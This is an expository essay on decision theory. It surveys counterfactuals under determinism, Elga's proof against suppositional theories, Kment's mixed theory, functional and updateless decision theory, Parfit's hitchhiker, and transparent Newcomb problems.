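Laws of nature are *deterministic* if the laws and the complete state of the world at any one moment together settle everything that happens at every other moment. Suppose the laws are deterministic and a woman does not raise her arm. If she had raised it, either the world would have been different all the way back or the laws would have been different, or at least broken. On Lewis's reading, the past would have been the same, but the laws would not have held. Gallow points out that we are inclined to affirm both that no law would have been violated and that the universe would have started out the same, but standard theories of counterfactuals have to reject one of these claims.

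This rarely matters, since few people's interests depend on it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed invented bets for which it does. Kment describes one with these payoffs:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the actual laws, makes it inevitable that you keep your arm down. You are certain of determinism, so you know that P is true if you keep your arm down and false if you raise it. Keeping it down therefore wins $1, and raising it loses $1. But you can't influence yesterday's state or the actual laws. If you hold the past fixed and let p be your credence in P, raising your arm is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. So on Gibbard and Harper's theory you should raise your arm, even though that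 is a bet on P, which you know is false if you raise it.

The second kind of bet is about the laws themselves. Suppose you are confident of a deterministic theory, D, and someone asks you whether it is true. If you care only about answering correctly, surely you should affirm D, yet keeping the past fixed leaves you with no reason to. Suppose D is true and the past determines that you will affirm it. If you had denied it instead, the past would have been the same, so D would have been false and your denial correct. Now suppose D is true and the past determines that you will deny it. Your denial is wrong, but if you had affirmed D, it would have been false and you would still have been wrong. So affirming D has no advantage over denying it, whether D is true or false.

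Some philosophers respond by keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary slightly. Their theory handles both bets correctly. But Kment rewrites the first bet so that it refers to the laws, whatever they may be, and to yesterday's state as it *actually* was. In this version, their theory gives the self-defeating advice to raise your arm.

### Why no way of supposing an act will do

Elga (2021) proved in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no cleverer reading can help. His proof covers every *suppositional* theory, one that values an act by averaging the values of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent performs it. Gibbard and Harper's theory is suppositional, and so is evidential decision theory, where supposing an act means conditioning on it.

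Elga's agent has the same beliefs and the same two options in both problems. In the bet on the laws, she raises her hand to affirm D and keeps it down to deny it. Her credence in D is above ½. In the other problem, which Elga calls "Newcomb on the past", H is the proposition that the condition of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. She gets a million dollars if H is true, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. She can't affect the world in 1900, so by the usual argument for taking both boxes, she should keep her hand down.

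Whatever way of supposing she uses, it gives probabilities to four combinations of H and D:

| Supposing that she | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because, if D is true, she raises her hand exactly when H is true. In the bet on the laws, affirming D is correct with probability a, and denying it is correct with probability d + f, so the natural answer requires a > d + f. In the bet on the past, raising her hand gives her probability a + b of getting the million, while keeping it down gives her probability d of getting it, plus a guaranteed $1,000. The two-boxer's argument applies however small the bonus is compared with the million, so it requires a + b ≤ d. Since probabilities can't be negative, the first condition implies a > d and the second implies a ≤ d, so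 they can't both hold.

The problem arises because she cannot follow the causal theorists' instruction to hold fixed her opinions about everything she cannot influence, which here includes both H and D. To keep the probability of H the same under both suppositions, we need a + b = d. To keep the probability of D the same, we need a = e. The second row must add up to 1, so 2a + b + f = 1, and a cannot be more than ½. But a is now her credence in D, which is more than ½.

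Evidential theorists aren't troubled, since they affirm D and will raise their hands for the million. Causal theorists have to give something up. Some deny that these are genuine decisions, arguing that if D is true, only one of the acts is compatible with the past and the laws. Kment doesn't find this obvious, since the past and the laws might determine an act by determining that someone makes a genuine decision to perform it.

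### Kment's mixture

On Kment's own theory, the agent should hold fixed all the facts that her decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws. When she evaluates an act, she should also assume that these facts allow it. In Ahmed's first bet, she therefore evaluates raising her arm by considering only the possibilities in which the past and the laws allow her to raise it. P is false in all of these, so raising her arm loses $1. By the same reasoning, keeping it down wins $1, so she keeps it down.

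The result is a mixture of the two older theories. The agent calculates an act's evidential value on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine what she does, and its causal value on the assumption that they do not. She then averages the two, weighting each by the probability of its assumption given that the act is possible. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time and the player thinks the box equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that her choice is determined, she uses the evidential values, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and if she is certain that it isn't, she uses the causal values, $500,000 and $501,000.

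Kment says that when she is unsure whether her choices are determined, the verdict depends on the details of her credences. With these figures, though, a small weight on determinism is enough to favor one-boxing. At a weight of 1%, one box is worth $504,900 and two are worth $496,100. The break-even weight is about 0.1%, so a two-boxer who adopts the theory must be almost sure that her choices are not determined.

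The theory's valuations also jump oddly. Suppose a player is sure that the past and the laws fix the chance of her choice at 99%, then at 99.9%, then at 99.99%. At every step, taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. But when she becomes certain that the past and the laws settle her choice completely, taking one box is suddenly worth $979,000 more. Kment replies that her credence that the million is there, given that the facts allow her to take one box, jumps at the same point, from 50% to 99%. This identifies the source of the jump, but someone who found the jump implausible might now doubt that she should be using that credence.

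Nor does the theory always give the natural answer about the laws. In another of Kment's cases, an agent has to affirm or deny a deterministic theory, L, and has three hypotheses:

- L is true and the past determines that she denies it (60%)
- L is true and the past determines that she affirms it (10%)
- L is false and her choice is a matter of chance (30%)

To evaluate affirming L, she drops the first hypothesis, which leaves a ¼ probability that L is true. To evaluate denying L, she drops the second, which leaves a ⅓ probability that L is false. So she should deny L, even though she is 70% confident that it is true. Kment considers this plausible on reflection. Elga proves that any theory of this type must fail to deliver one of the two verdicts in some case, and Kment's theory fails to deliver each of them in some cases.

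Fusco tries to keep both by challenging a different assumption, that the agent has the same credences in Elga's two problems. The agent may start with the same credences in each, but as she deliberates she becomes surer of what she will do, and hence of what the laws predict she will do. By the time she acts, her credences in the two problems may differ, so the algebra no longer applies. Fusco admits that this won't help an agent who faces both problems at once. But such an agent has a single combined set of payoffs, and in Fusco's example of such a combination neither act dominates, so a causal theorist has no prior commitment to defend.

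### Changing one copy or every copy

Functional decision theory varies something else. Two players in separate rooms can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives a million dollars if the *other* leaves the thousand. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, though both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. Its payoff table is the same as that of Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the forecast. In the *twin* version, the players are exact copies of each other in identical rooms.

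A causal theorist imagines changing only one physical copy, so that she leaves the money while her twin does whatever her twin is going to do. She concludes that taking it pays $1,000 more. But if the laws are deterministic, exact copies in identical conditions must act alike. To imagine only one of them leaving the money, she has to suppose a miracle in one room and not the other, after which the two are no longer copies. A functional theorist instead supposes that the procedure shared by every copy outputs "leave it", so both leave the money and each gets $1 million. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, the forerunner of FDT, recommends cooperation in the one-shot dilemma because it represents the decision-maker as a computation. Leslie (1991) had reached a similar conclusion by imagining an exact double in another half of the universe. He could get a bird killed there just by throwing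 a stone the right way here, which he called "quasi-causing" the bird's death.

According to thiagovscoelho, José Luis Bermúdez objects that the players in a real prisoner's dilemma choose independently, so once we make them reason alike, we no longer have a game between two people. A functional decision theorist can agree, because she thinks there is only one decision, which takes effect in two places.

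Her supposition is a *logical counterfactual*, one whose "if" clause contradicts mathematics or logic. If the laws are deterministic, anyone who imagines a different act has to give up the actual past, the actual laws or logical consistency. Giving up consistency looks more extreme than supposing a small miracle, but some causal theorists have considered it too. Kment describes a proposal by Daniel Nolan in which the relevant worlds keep the actual past and laws even when these together rule out the act, which makes those worlds impossible.

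### Which processes run your algorithm?

One of the objections to FDT that the philosopher William MacAskill makes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is that a predictor may succeed without running the agent's algorithm or anything like it. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor only asks where people come from. Or the predictor paints the transparent box green, knowing that the agent can't resist her favourite colour. FDT ignores mere statistical correlations, so it apparently recommends taking both boxes in these cases. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor makes the prediction.

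Abram Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could simply accept two-boxing here. They can also point out that an agent usually knows where she comes from. If a Scot knows that the predictor puts a million in the box for every Scot, she can expect it to be there whatever she does, so an evidential theorist would also tell her to take both boxes. This is a version of the *tickle defence*, which holds that once an agent knows about the trait that links her act to some other fact, her act is no further evidence of that fact. MacAskill's point still applies to traits an agent cannot detect. If the predictor reads an unfamiliar gene, evidential theorists take one box and functional theorists take two.

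He next asks us to imagine a physical cause, such as a lesion, that both puts money in the box and makes the player tend to take only that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In a second version, the lesion affects the box's contents through another agent, who examines the lesion, predicts what the player will do, and fills the box accordingly. FDT presumably now recommends taking one box. If we make this agent gradually simpler, until she barely understands what she is doing, then at some point a tiny physical difference reverses FDT's advice, as also happens in Kment's theory.

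A functional theorist who isn't sure whether the process computes her decision could soften the jump by weighting the two verdicts by their probabilities. The expected values would then change smoothly as the process becomes simpler. But this assumes there is a fact for her to be unsure about, and MacAskill denies that too. He describes a foreign calculator that works just like ours except that it shows a minus sign only where ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" abroad, the calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer. If it means "positive", the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours in another notation. The calculator is physically the same in both cases. So whether a predictor has run your algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, depends on how we interpret the predictor's symbols.

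The interpretation arguably makes no difference for these two calculators, because both displays depend on the same sum and would have changed if it had come out differently. FDT requires only this kind of dependence from a predictor. MacAskill anticipates this reply and answers that the dependence is just as open to interpretation. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs a great many algorithms at once. If some part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as your reasoning, supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy as well as a different forecast. He also doubts that we can make sense of the supposition at all. If 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, physics would presumably collapse along with arithmetic, and the nearest such world might contain no atoms, and therefore no boxes of money.

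In a reply posted under the critique, Demski concedes that "FDT" was meant as an umbrella term and was left vague partly on purpose. Demski adds that rival theories have similar trouble with agents who are computer programs and can prove things about their own actions, and that many of the cases can be handled by choosing a policy in advance, without logical counterfactuals. Neither point explains which processes depend on a decision. Until someone explains this, FDT gives unclear advice about nearly all agents other than exact copies.

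### What a fuller description can settle

A careful author could fill in many of these details. If she stipulates that the laws are deterministic, that the predictor runs an exact copy of the player, and that the player knows all this, Kment's theory and FDT both recommend taking one box. Both recommend taking two if the choice is instead a matter of chance and the predictor reads a gene the player knows nothing about. Some people may disagree about Newcomb's problem only because they have pictured different predictors.

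Other disagreements remain after any such stipulation. Evidential decision theory recommends one box in both of these versions, and Gibbard and Harper's theory recommends two. Elga's pair of problems shows this more clearly, because the agent's beliefs, available acts and lack of influence are the same in both, and only the payoffs differ. She could not learn from a further fact about 1900, or about the laws, that she should hold the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she bets on the past. Elga considers a theory that would let her switch in this way, and finds it hard to say what she should do when one choice combines both bets.

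## In Parfit's hitchhiker, is the act or the policy being judged?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor has done. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described a case in which she does know, because by the time she acts she has already received the benefit of being predicted. He used it to examine the view that a rational person always does what will be best for herself.

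A woman's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. She stops the only other driver around, a stranger, and promises him a great reward if he takes her home, where she keeps her money. Parfit assumes that she never does anything she believes will be worse for her, and that she cannot lie convincingly because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away. Once she is home, paying will only cost her money, so she knows she would break the promise. The driver knows this too, so he leaves her in the desert for the night.

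Parfit thinks the hitchhiker cannot simply decide to keep the promise, even though that decision would get her home, because people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do. If she can decide to pay, she must already believe that she sometimes acts against her own interests.

### What later versions changed

Decision theorists have since made the case a matter of life and death and specified the payment. In Yudkowsky's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (2016), the traveller is running out of water and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying fleeting facial expressions. He asks whether she can honestly say that she will give him $1,000 from a cash machine in town. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy and that dying would be a $1,000,000 loss to the traveller. In Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment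 theory"* (2026), the traveller makes no promise, and a near-perfect predictor takes her to town only if he predicts that she will pay.

| | Parfit | Yudkowsky and Soares | Schmied |
|---|---|---|---|
| At stake | A night in the desert | Her life | Her life |
| Does she promise to pay? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the driver can do | See through any lie | Detect lies with 99% accuracy | Predict her act almost perfectly |
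| Can she bind herself? | Only by changing her character or beliefs | No | Only by a resolution made beforehand |

The promise brings morality into the case. Many people would pay because they had given their word, or because the driver had saved their life. If the traveller cares about these reasons more than about $1,000, she should pay under every theory, and the puzzle disappears. Yudkowsky therefore asks what would happen to an ideally selfish agent.

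It also matters whether the driver detects lies or predicts acts. A traveller who sincerely expects to pay, then changes her mind at the cash machine, has not lied, so she would get past a lie detector but not a good predictor. Parfit rules out this case by assuming that she would not believe she was going to pay unless it was true. Yudkowsky and Soares rule it out by assuming that their agents are smart enough to know what they will do in town.

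### The view from the desert and the view from the town

Suppose the driver correctly predicts 99% of the travellers who would pay and 99% of those who would not, and that dying in the desert has a value of zero. In the desert, the traveller can compare being someone who will pay with being someone who will refuse.

Payer: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010

Refuser: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

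In town, she can compare paying with refusing.

Pay: $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000

Refuse: $1,000,000

Evaluated from the desert, being a payer is better by $979,010, but evaluated from the town, refusing is better by $1,000. This conflict arises even if the driver is only slightly more accurate than chance, since being a payer is the better prospect whenever his accuracy is above about 50.03%. Nobody disputes either calculation. The first compares kinds of traveller, while the second compares acts and uses the information that she has arrived.

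Causal decision theory (CDT) endorses both results. A traveller who follows CDT would swallow a pill that made her pay on arrival, because it would raise her chance of rescue from 1% to 99%. Without the pill, she reaches town only if the driver makes a mistake, and once there she keeps her money, because paying can't affect a ride she has already had. She applies the same rule both times, judging each act by its effects. The usual story has no pill, so she can foresee that she will refuse to pay, the driver can see that she foresees it, and she almost certainly dies.

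Evidential decision theory (EDT) does no better, although it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where the choice is evidence of what the predictor did. In town, the traveller already knows that the driver rescued her, so paying can't be further evidence of it. Given that she has arrived, paying is worth $999,000 and refusing is worth $1,000,000, so she refuses. Like the causal theorist, she knows while still in the desert that she will refuse.

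Under functional decision theory (FDT), the hitchhiker pays. Yudkowsky explains that her algorithm's output in town determines both whether she pays and what she knows in the desert about whether she will pay, which she can't keep from showing on her face. So when she stands at the cash machine and supposes that her algorithm outputs "refuse", she also supposes that the driver foresaw this and left her to die. She knows that she is in town, but she doesn't hold that fact fixed when she considers refusing. An updateless agent also pays, but reasons differently. She looks for the best policy without taking her arrival into account, finds that it includes "if in town, pay", and doesn't recalculate when she gets there.

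### Rational irrationality

We can evaluate the traveller's act on this occasion, her disposition (a standing tendency to pay, or not to pay, in such situations), and her decision procedure (the method she uses to work out what to do). Everyone in this debate agrees that in the desert it is good to have the disposition to pay, but they disagree about what this implies for the act.

Parfit accepts that the self-interest theory is "indirectly self-defeating", meaning that people can do worse by being purely self-interested even if they never make a mistake. He does not count this against the theory, because the theory itself implies that such people should change their dispositions if they can, even if the new dispositions would lead them to act irrationally.

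His main example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. If he opens it, the robber will probably kill them all anyway to get rid of the witnesses. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should go ahead and kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is crazy. Parfit concludes that an act can be irrational even when it was rational to get into the state that caused it and would be irrational to leave that state. The traveller's payment could be an irrational act of this kind.

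The philosopher David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises him as arguing that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because having it gives one the highest utility attainable in practice. It is then rational to act on that disposition. For Gauthier, the act is rational because the disposition is, so a traveller who was right to become trustworthy is right to pay.

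In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) attacks this inference with a story about two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and is disposed to carry out his threats whatever the consequences. The other avoids becoming his slave by making herself someone who ignores threats. Each knows exactly how the other is disposed to act, so this should keep her safe. But in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she hands over a coconut. It was rational for her to become someone who ignores threats, and the question is whether it is also rational to ignore this one and die for a coconut. Gauthier at first said that it was.

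He later weakened his view. By 1994, MacIntosh reports, he held that acting on an intention is irrational when one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. On this view, the woman with the coconut no longer has to act on her disposition, since it is about to kill her. The hitchhiker can still rationally pay, because without her intention to pay she would be dead. Parfit responds with a version of the example in which the woman's disposition had saved her life some years earlier. She is still better off for having acquired it, so on the revised view she should still let herself be blown up, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

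Parfit thinks Gauthier would do better to say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is in one's interests to have it. But this version no longer supports the hitchhiker's payment. Her trustworthiness was valuable while the driver was judging whether she would pay. Once she is in town, it costs her $1,000, and she would gain by losing it just long enough to leave without paying. So even a theory that judges acts by dispositions has to say when to evaluate the disposition, because the timing can change whether paying is rational.

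Gauthier also argued, about nuclear deterrence, that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, one cannot consistently reject the acts the policy requires. Parfit replies that a beneficial policy does not require the harmful acts. The disposition brings the benefit, and the acts are its unwelcome side effects. On this view, the driver responds to the hitchhiker's willingness to pay, and the payment itself gets her nothing. A functional decision theorist will object that if the driver predicts well enough, she can't have the willingness without the payment. That is true, but it doesn't settle the argument. The insane father can't have the protection of his insanity without some risk of crazy acts, and few people would call those acts rational.

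As Parfit says, he and Gauthier agree about which dispositions to acquire. On both the self-interest theory and Gauthier's revision of it, we should become trustworthy when this is best for us. They differ only over whether we then act rationally when we keep a promise that is worse for us to keep. This difference has practical consequences for anyone who finds it hard to do what she believes is irrational, even though it can sound like a dispute about a word. If the traveller can't sincerely intend to pay while she thinks paying would be foolish, she may have to change her beliefs about rationality to survive. Parfit accepts this and suggests that she might need a hypnotist, but he denies that the new belief would be true because it was useful. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, that belief would be worth having but still false.

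### Separate verdicts on acts and agents

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill puts Parfit's position more tidily. He suggests applying CDT to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might want to evaluate, which he calls "Global CDT". On this view, refusing to pay once in town is the right act, and a person who pays is the right sort of person to be, because each has the best consequences. MacAskill rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" because no single thing here is both rational and irrational: paying is an irrational act that results from a disposition it is rational to have.

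He thinks this captures what is attractive about FDT. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which decision procedure would serve an agent best over her lifetime, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. Similarly, a chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she plays better if she follows rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. If FDT is advice about procedures, it doesn't compete with CDT.

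Yudkowsky and Soares object to a theory that has to be overridden in this way. If it is rational to bind oneself to pay, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had. Binding oneself takes foresight and may be expensive or impossible, as it is for someone who didn't expect her car to break down. An agent who simply acts as she would have bound herself to act needs no pill. They also expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and CDT instead advises its followers to stop using it in future problems of this kind. (Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this and hold that a rational person can be inconsistent over time.)

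Parfit had already considered a theory that implies everyone should believe some other theory, and called it "self-effacing". He saw no reason to think such a theory must be false, though we might hope that the true theory of rationality is one we should believe. Parfit seems right about this, but Yudkowsky and Soares can still say that they want a theory to guide choices, and that a true theory is not much use for that if its followers should try to forget it.

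Demski's reply to MacAskill makes it harder to judge the act separately. If we may evaluate anything, we may evaluate the output of the traveller's algorithm given the input "I am in town". If the driver's model of her runs the same algorithm, then supposing that this output is "pay" also changes the driver's forecast. So Global CDT seems to rate "pay" as the best output but refusing as the best act. Her character and her act can receive different verdicts because she forms her character years before she acts. But her algorithm's output in town and her act in town are the same event under two descriptions, so she can't refuse while her algorithm outputs "pay". MacAskill could answer that only the act is under her causal control by then, or that there is no fact about which algorithm the driver ran. Either answer returns to the dispute about what she should vary, so allowing more things to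 be evaluated doesn't settle it.

### Two proposals from July 2026

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Schmied proposes that supporters of FDT stop calling their subject decision theory. Schmied starts with a blackmail case, in which a near-perfect predictor will threaten to reveal an embarrassing secret only if he expects his victim to pay him $100. Everyone agrees that the victim should bind herself in advance not to pay, if she can. Schmied then suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this the "great commitment", and the study of what it covers "commitment theory".

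A traveller who has made this commitment arrives in town and wishes she could keep the $1,000. She considers paying "obviously irrational", but she pays because she would have committed to it in the desert. She acts as FDT recommends but evaluates the act as Parfit does. Schmied thinks this will appeal to people who can't believe that paying is rational, and compares the commitment to telling yourself at night to get up early. Schmied says it is an empirical matter whether someone could keep the commitment when it required a very large sacrifice.

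Schmied calls the commitment "tautologically" good, but a commitment that looks good beforehand can turn out as badly as the one on Parfit's island. The commitment also doesn't cover everyone FDT covers. The driver misreads one refuser in a hundred, and that traveller reaches town without having committed herself to anything. A commitment made now might help her with future drivers, but CDT gives her no reason to let it cover this debt. FDT tells her to pay anyway. Schmied argues that this gap hardly affects real people, since nobody has been predicting their earlier selves closely enough for it to matter. The misread traveller is an exception because the example stipulates a driver who predicts that closely.

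Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, objected in the comments that Schmied gives up too much. Dai thinks "rational" is a core part of what we mean by "should". Until someone rules out a theory on which we should be rational at all times, Dai would not agree that we should make our future selves irrational. Schmied partly agrees. The proposal is meant to make conversations easier, and Schmied thinks that FDT's supporters are closer to the truth and that nobody can fully defend their position without metaphysics.

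*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026), published five days earlier, keeps the name "decision theory" but drops FDT's impossible suppositions. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then uses ordinary evidence, such as tests and track records, to look for processes that match her own decision process once inputs and outputs are relabelled. If she finds a match she can exploit, she picks the response that does best if the matching process responds in the same way, allowing for the chance that she is wrong about the match. Otherwise she follows CDT.

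The hitchhiker also has to be able to carry out the response. She would like to appear completely trustworthy, but a person may not be able to do that at will. The post suggests that she might instead make herself genuinely willing to pay by concentrating on her gratitude to the driver. This is psychologically plausible, but it changes the problem. If she becomes grateful enough to prefer paying to keeping $1,000, CDT will also tell her to pay when she gets to town. If the gratitude fades on the way, she still faces Parfit's original problem of whether to pay once her willingness to pay has already got her the ride.

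The post calls the driver a "counterfactual" predictor because he acts on what the traveller would do in a situation that may never arise. Its author argues that such a predictor is another player in a game, and that players often accept a loss in one branch of a game to do better in the others. As the author puts it, "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". The author doubts that the word "rational" settles which side is right, and sees the dispute as an old one in game theory about whether to keep a commitment that is no longer beneficial.

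## What exactly is predicted when both boxes are transparent?

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a million dollars in the large box and $1,000 in the small one, and must decide whether to take both boxes or only the large one. The predictor put the million there only because it expected her to leave the thousand.

Her position is much like that of Parfit's hitchhiker at the cash machine. Adding $1,000 to every outcome in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the hitchhiker gives the payoffs for the transparent boxes. The only difference is that an agent who finds the large box empty can still take the $1,000 or leave it, while a traveller left in the desert has nothing more to decide. This second choice makes the problem surprisingly hard to state, even though it looks trivial.

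MacDermott and colleagues trace the transparent version of Newcomb's problem to Gibbard and Harper. In some later versions, including one Gauthier published in 1989, the predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. This rule doesn't work when both boxes are transparent, though it resembles the rule in the ordinary problem.

### An agent who always proves the predictor wrong

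Suppose a contrary agent takes only the large box if she sees that it is empty, and both boxes if she sees that it is full. If the predictor forecasts that she will take one box, it fills the large box, and she takes both. If it forecasts that she will take both, it leaves the large box empty, and she takes only that one, so the forecast is wrong either way. Her policy is foolish, but she could easily follow it, and then the predictor can't be as accurate as the story requires, which is nearly always right.

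An agent with the opposite policy, who takes one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty, makes either forecast come true. So the story doesn't determine whether she will find the large box full or empty.

Decision theorists have repaired the problem in two ways. The philosopher Christopher Meacham stipulated in 2010 that agents may not follow policies like the contrary agent's. The computer scientist Gary Drescher had already changed what the predictor predicts, in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. Drescher's predictor asks what the agent would do *if she saw a full box*, and fills the box only if she would then take that box alone. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt this rule, as do MacDermott and colleagues. This is what the large box contains under each rule, if the predictor makes no mistakes:

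| The agent's policy | Predictor forecasts what she will do | Predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Full | Full |
| Always take both | Empty | Empty |
| One if full, both if empty | Full or empty | Full |
| Both if full, one if empty | Neither is consistent | Empty |

Meacham's ban removes the last row but leaves the third row unsettled. It also protects the predictor's record by restricting the agent, although nothing in the room would stop her from following the forbidden policy. Drescher's rule determines the contents for every policy. Under it, the contrary agent finds the large box empty, takes only that box, and gets nothing. Her choice doesn't prove the predictor wrong, because the prediction was about what she would do if she saw the large box full, and she saw it empty.

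MacDermott and colleagues generalise Drescher's repair. They hold that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's policy rather than her act, and that a forecast of how she would respond to one particular sight is a special case. Their reason is that the original rule creates a loop in a causal diagram. One arrow runs from her decision to the prediction, because the forecast matches what she does, and another runs from the prediction to her decision, because she sees the result of the forecast before she chooses. Diagrams of this kind do not allow loops, since we calculate the probabilities of each variable from those of the variables that point to it, and in a loop we have nowhere to start.

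The contradiction arises even without unusual assumptions about causation. Suppose we stipulate only that the large box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box, and empty in 99% of the cases where she takes both. The contrary agent, who takes both boxes when she sees that the large one is full and only the large one when she sees that it is empty, would reduce both figures to zero. If the prediction instead depends on the agent's policy for responding to what she sees, we can stipulate any accuracy and any policy without contradiction.

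### What each policy is worth

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about what an agent would do on seeing that the large box is full. MacDermott and colleagues compare an agent who always takes both boxes with one who takes only the large box when it is full and both when it is empty.

Always both: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One if full, both if empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

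The second agent does $10 better than a one-boxer in the original problem. When the predictor misjudges her, she can see that the large box is empty, so she takes the thousand.

Both figures are averages from before the agent looks. Once she sees the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. Followers of CDT and EDT therefore take both, and because the predictor foresees this, they hardly ever see a million. MacDermott and colleagues point out that either would gladly bind herself beforehand to take one box from a full pair. (For a causal theorist, "beforehand" has to mean before the predictor makes the forecast. After that, binding herself could no longer affect what is in the box.)

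These results depend on which observation the predictor considers. Suppose it fills the large box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it *empty*. The contrary agent now has the best policy. She finds the box full 99% of the time and takes both, and otherwise takes only the empty box and gets nothing, so she averages 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. Changing "full" to "empty" in the description of the predictor reverses the advice for an agent who chooses her policy in advance. She should now take both boxes when she sees the million and leave the $1,000 behind when she doesn't. So when the boxes are transparent, we need to know which observation the prediction concerns, as well as whether someone is a one-boxer.

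### Six theories and three problems

MacDermott and colleagues use the transparent boxes to separate two features of a decision theory that writers often conflate. One is whether the theory is evidential, causal or functional. The other is whether it is *updateful*, meaning that it evaluates acts given what the agent has observed, or updateless. Combining the two features gives six theories. The ordinary forms of EDT and CDT are updateful, and FDT is updateless.

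| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent column, only the second feature matters, which is whether the theory updates on what the agent sees. The three updateful theories recommend taking two boxes, and the three updateless ones recommend taking one. FDT's controversial suppositions about mathematics are therefore not needed to recommend one box here. A causal theorist who evaluated policies from her standpoint before seeing the boxes' contents would also take only one, because her policy is an ordinary physical cause of the prediction.

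The last column shows the reverse. The twins observe nothing before they choose, so it makes no difference whether a theory updates. Both versions of CDT recommend defecting because they vary one twin's choice while holding the other's fixed.

To become updateless, an agent has to choose a policy instead of an act, and she has to stop conditioning on what she sees. If she makes only the first change and compares policies on the assumption that the large box is full, the best policy still takes both boxes, because the million is there under every policy she considers.

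The table also shows which part of a theory an objection targets. Someone who finds it absurd to leave $1,000 in plain view is objecting to updatelessness, and a better account of logical counterfactuals would not satisfy her. Someone who doubts that there is a fact about which processes run her algorithm is objecting to FDT but not to updateless EDT, which requires only ordinary statistics about policies and outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

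### Two models of evidential decision theory

The table's first entry for the transparent boxes is open to dispute. In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) also give a formal account of EDT, and conclude that it recommends taking *one* box even when both are transparent. They call this result surprising but say it follows by the same reasoning as in the original problem.

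The framework comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes fit together. It represents random processes and constraints that some results must satisfy. In this framework, an evidential theorist asks which act she would observe herself to have done in the best outcome.

They publish a short program that answers this for the opaque box. The program starts by independently giving each act and each forecast a probability of ½. It then discards every combination in which the forecast doesn't match the act. To evaluate taking one box, it also discards every combination in which the agent takes both, and averages the remaining payoffs. Only the combination with a full large box remains. When it evaluates taking both boxes, only the combination with an empty large box remains, so taking one box has the higher average payoff.

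In Di Lavore and Román's general recipe, the agent may observe part of her surroundings before she acts. But the recipe evaluates an act by conditioning on the act and on the constraints of the problem, and does not add the particular thing she observed. This appears to be the step that separates the two papers. MacDermott and colleagues condition on the act *and* on the sight of a full box. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the extra condition reverses the recommendation:

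| | Given the act | Given the act and a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

(Di Lavore and Román's program assumes that forecast and act always match. If we added the extra condition to it, no combination in which the agent takes both boxes would survive, and the value of taking both would be undefined.)

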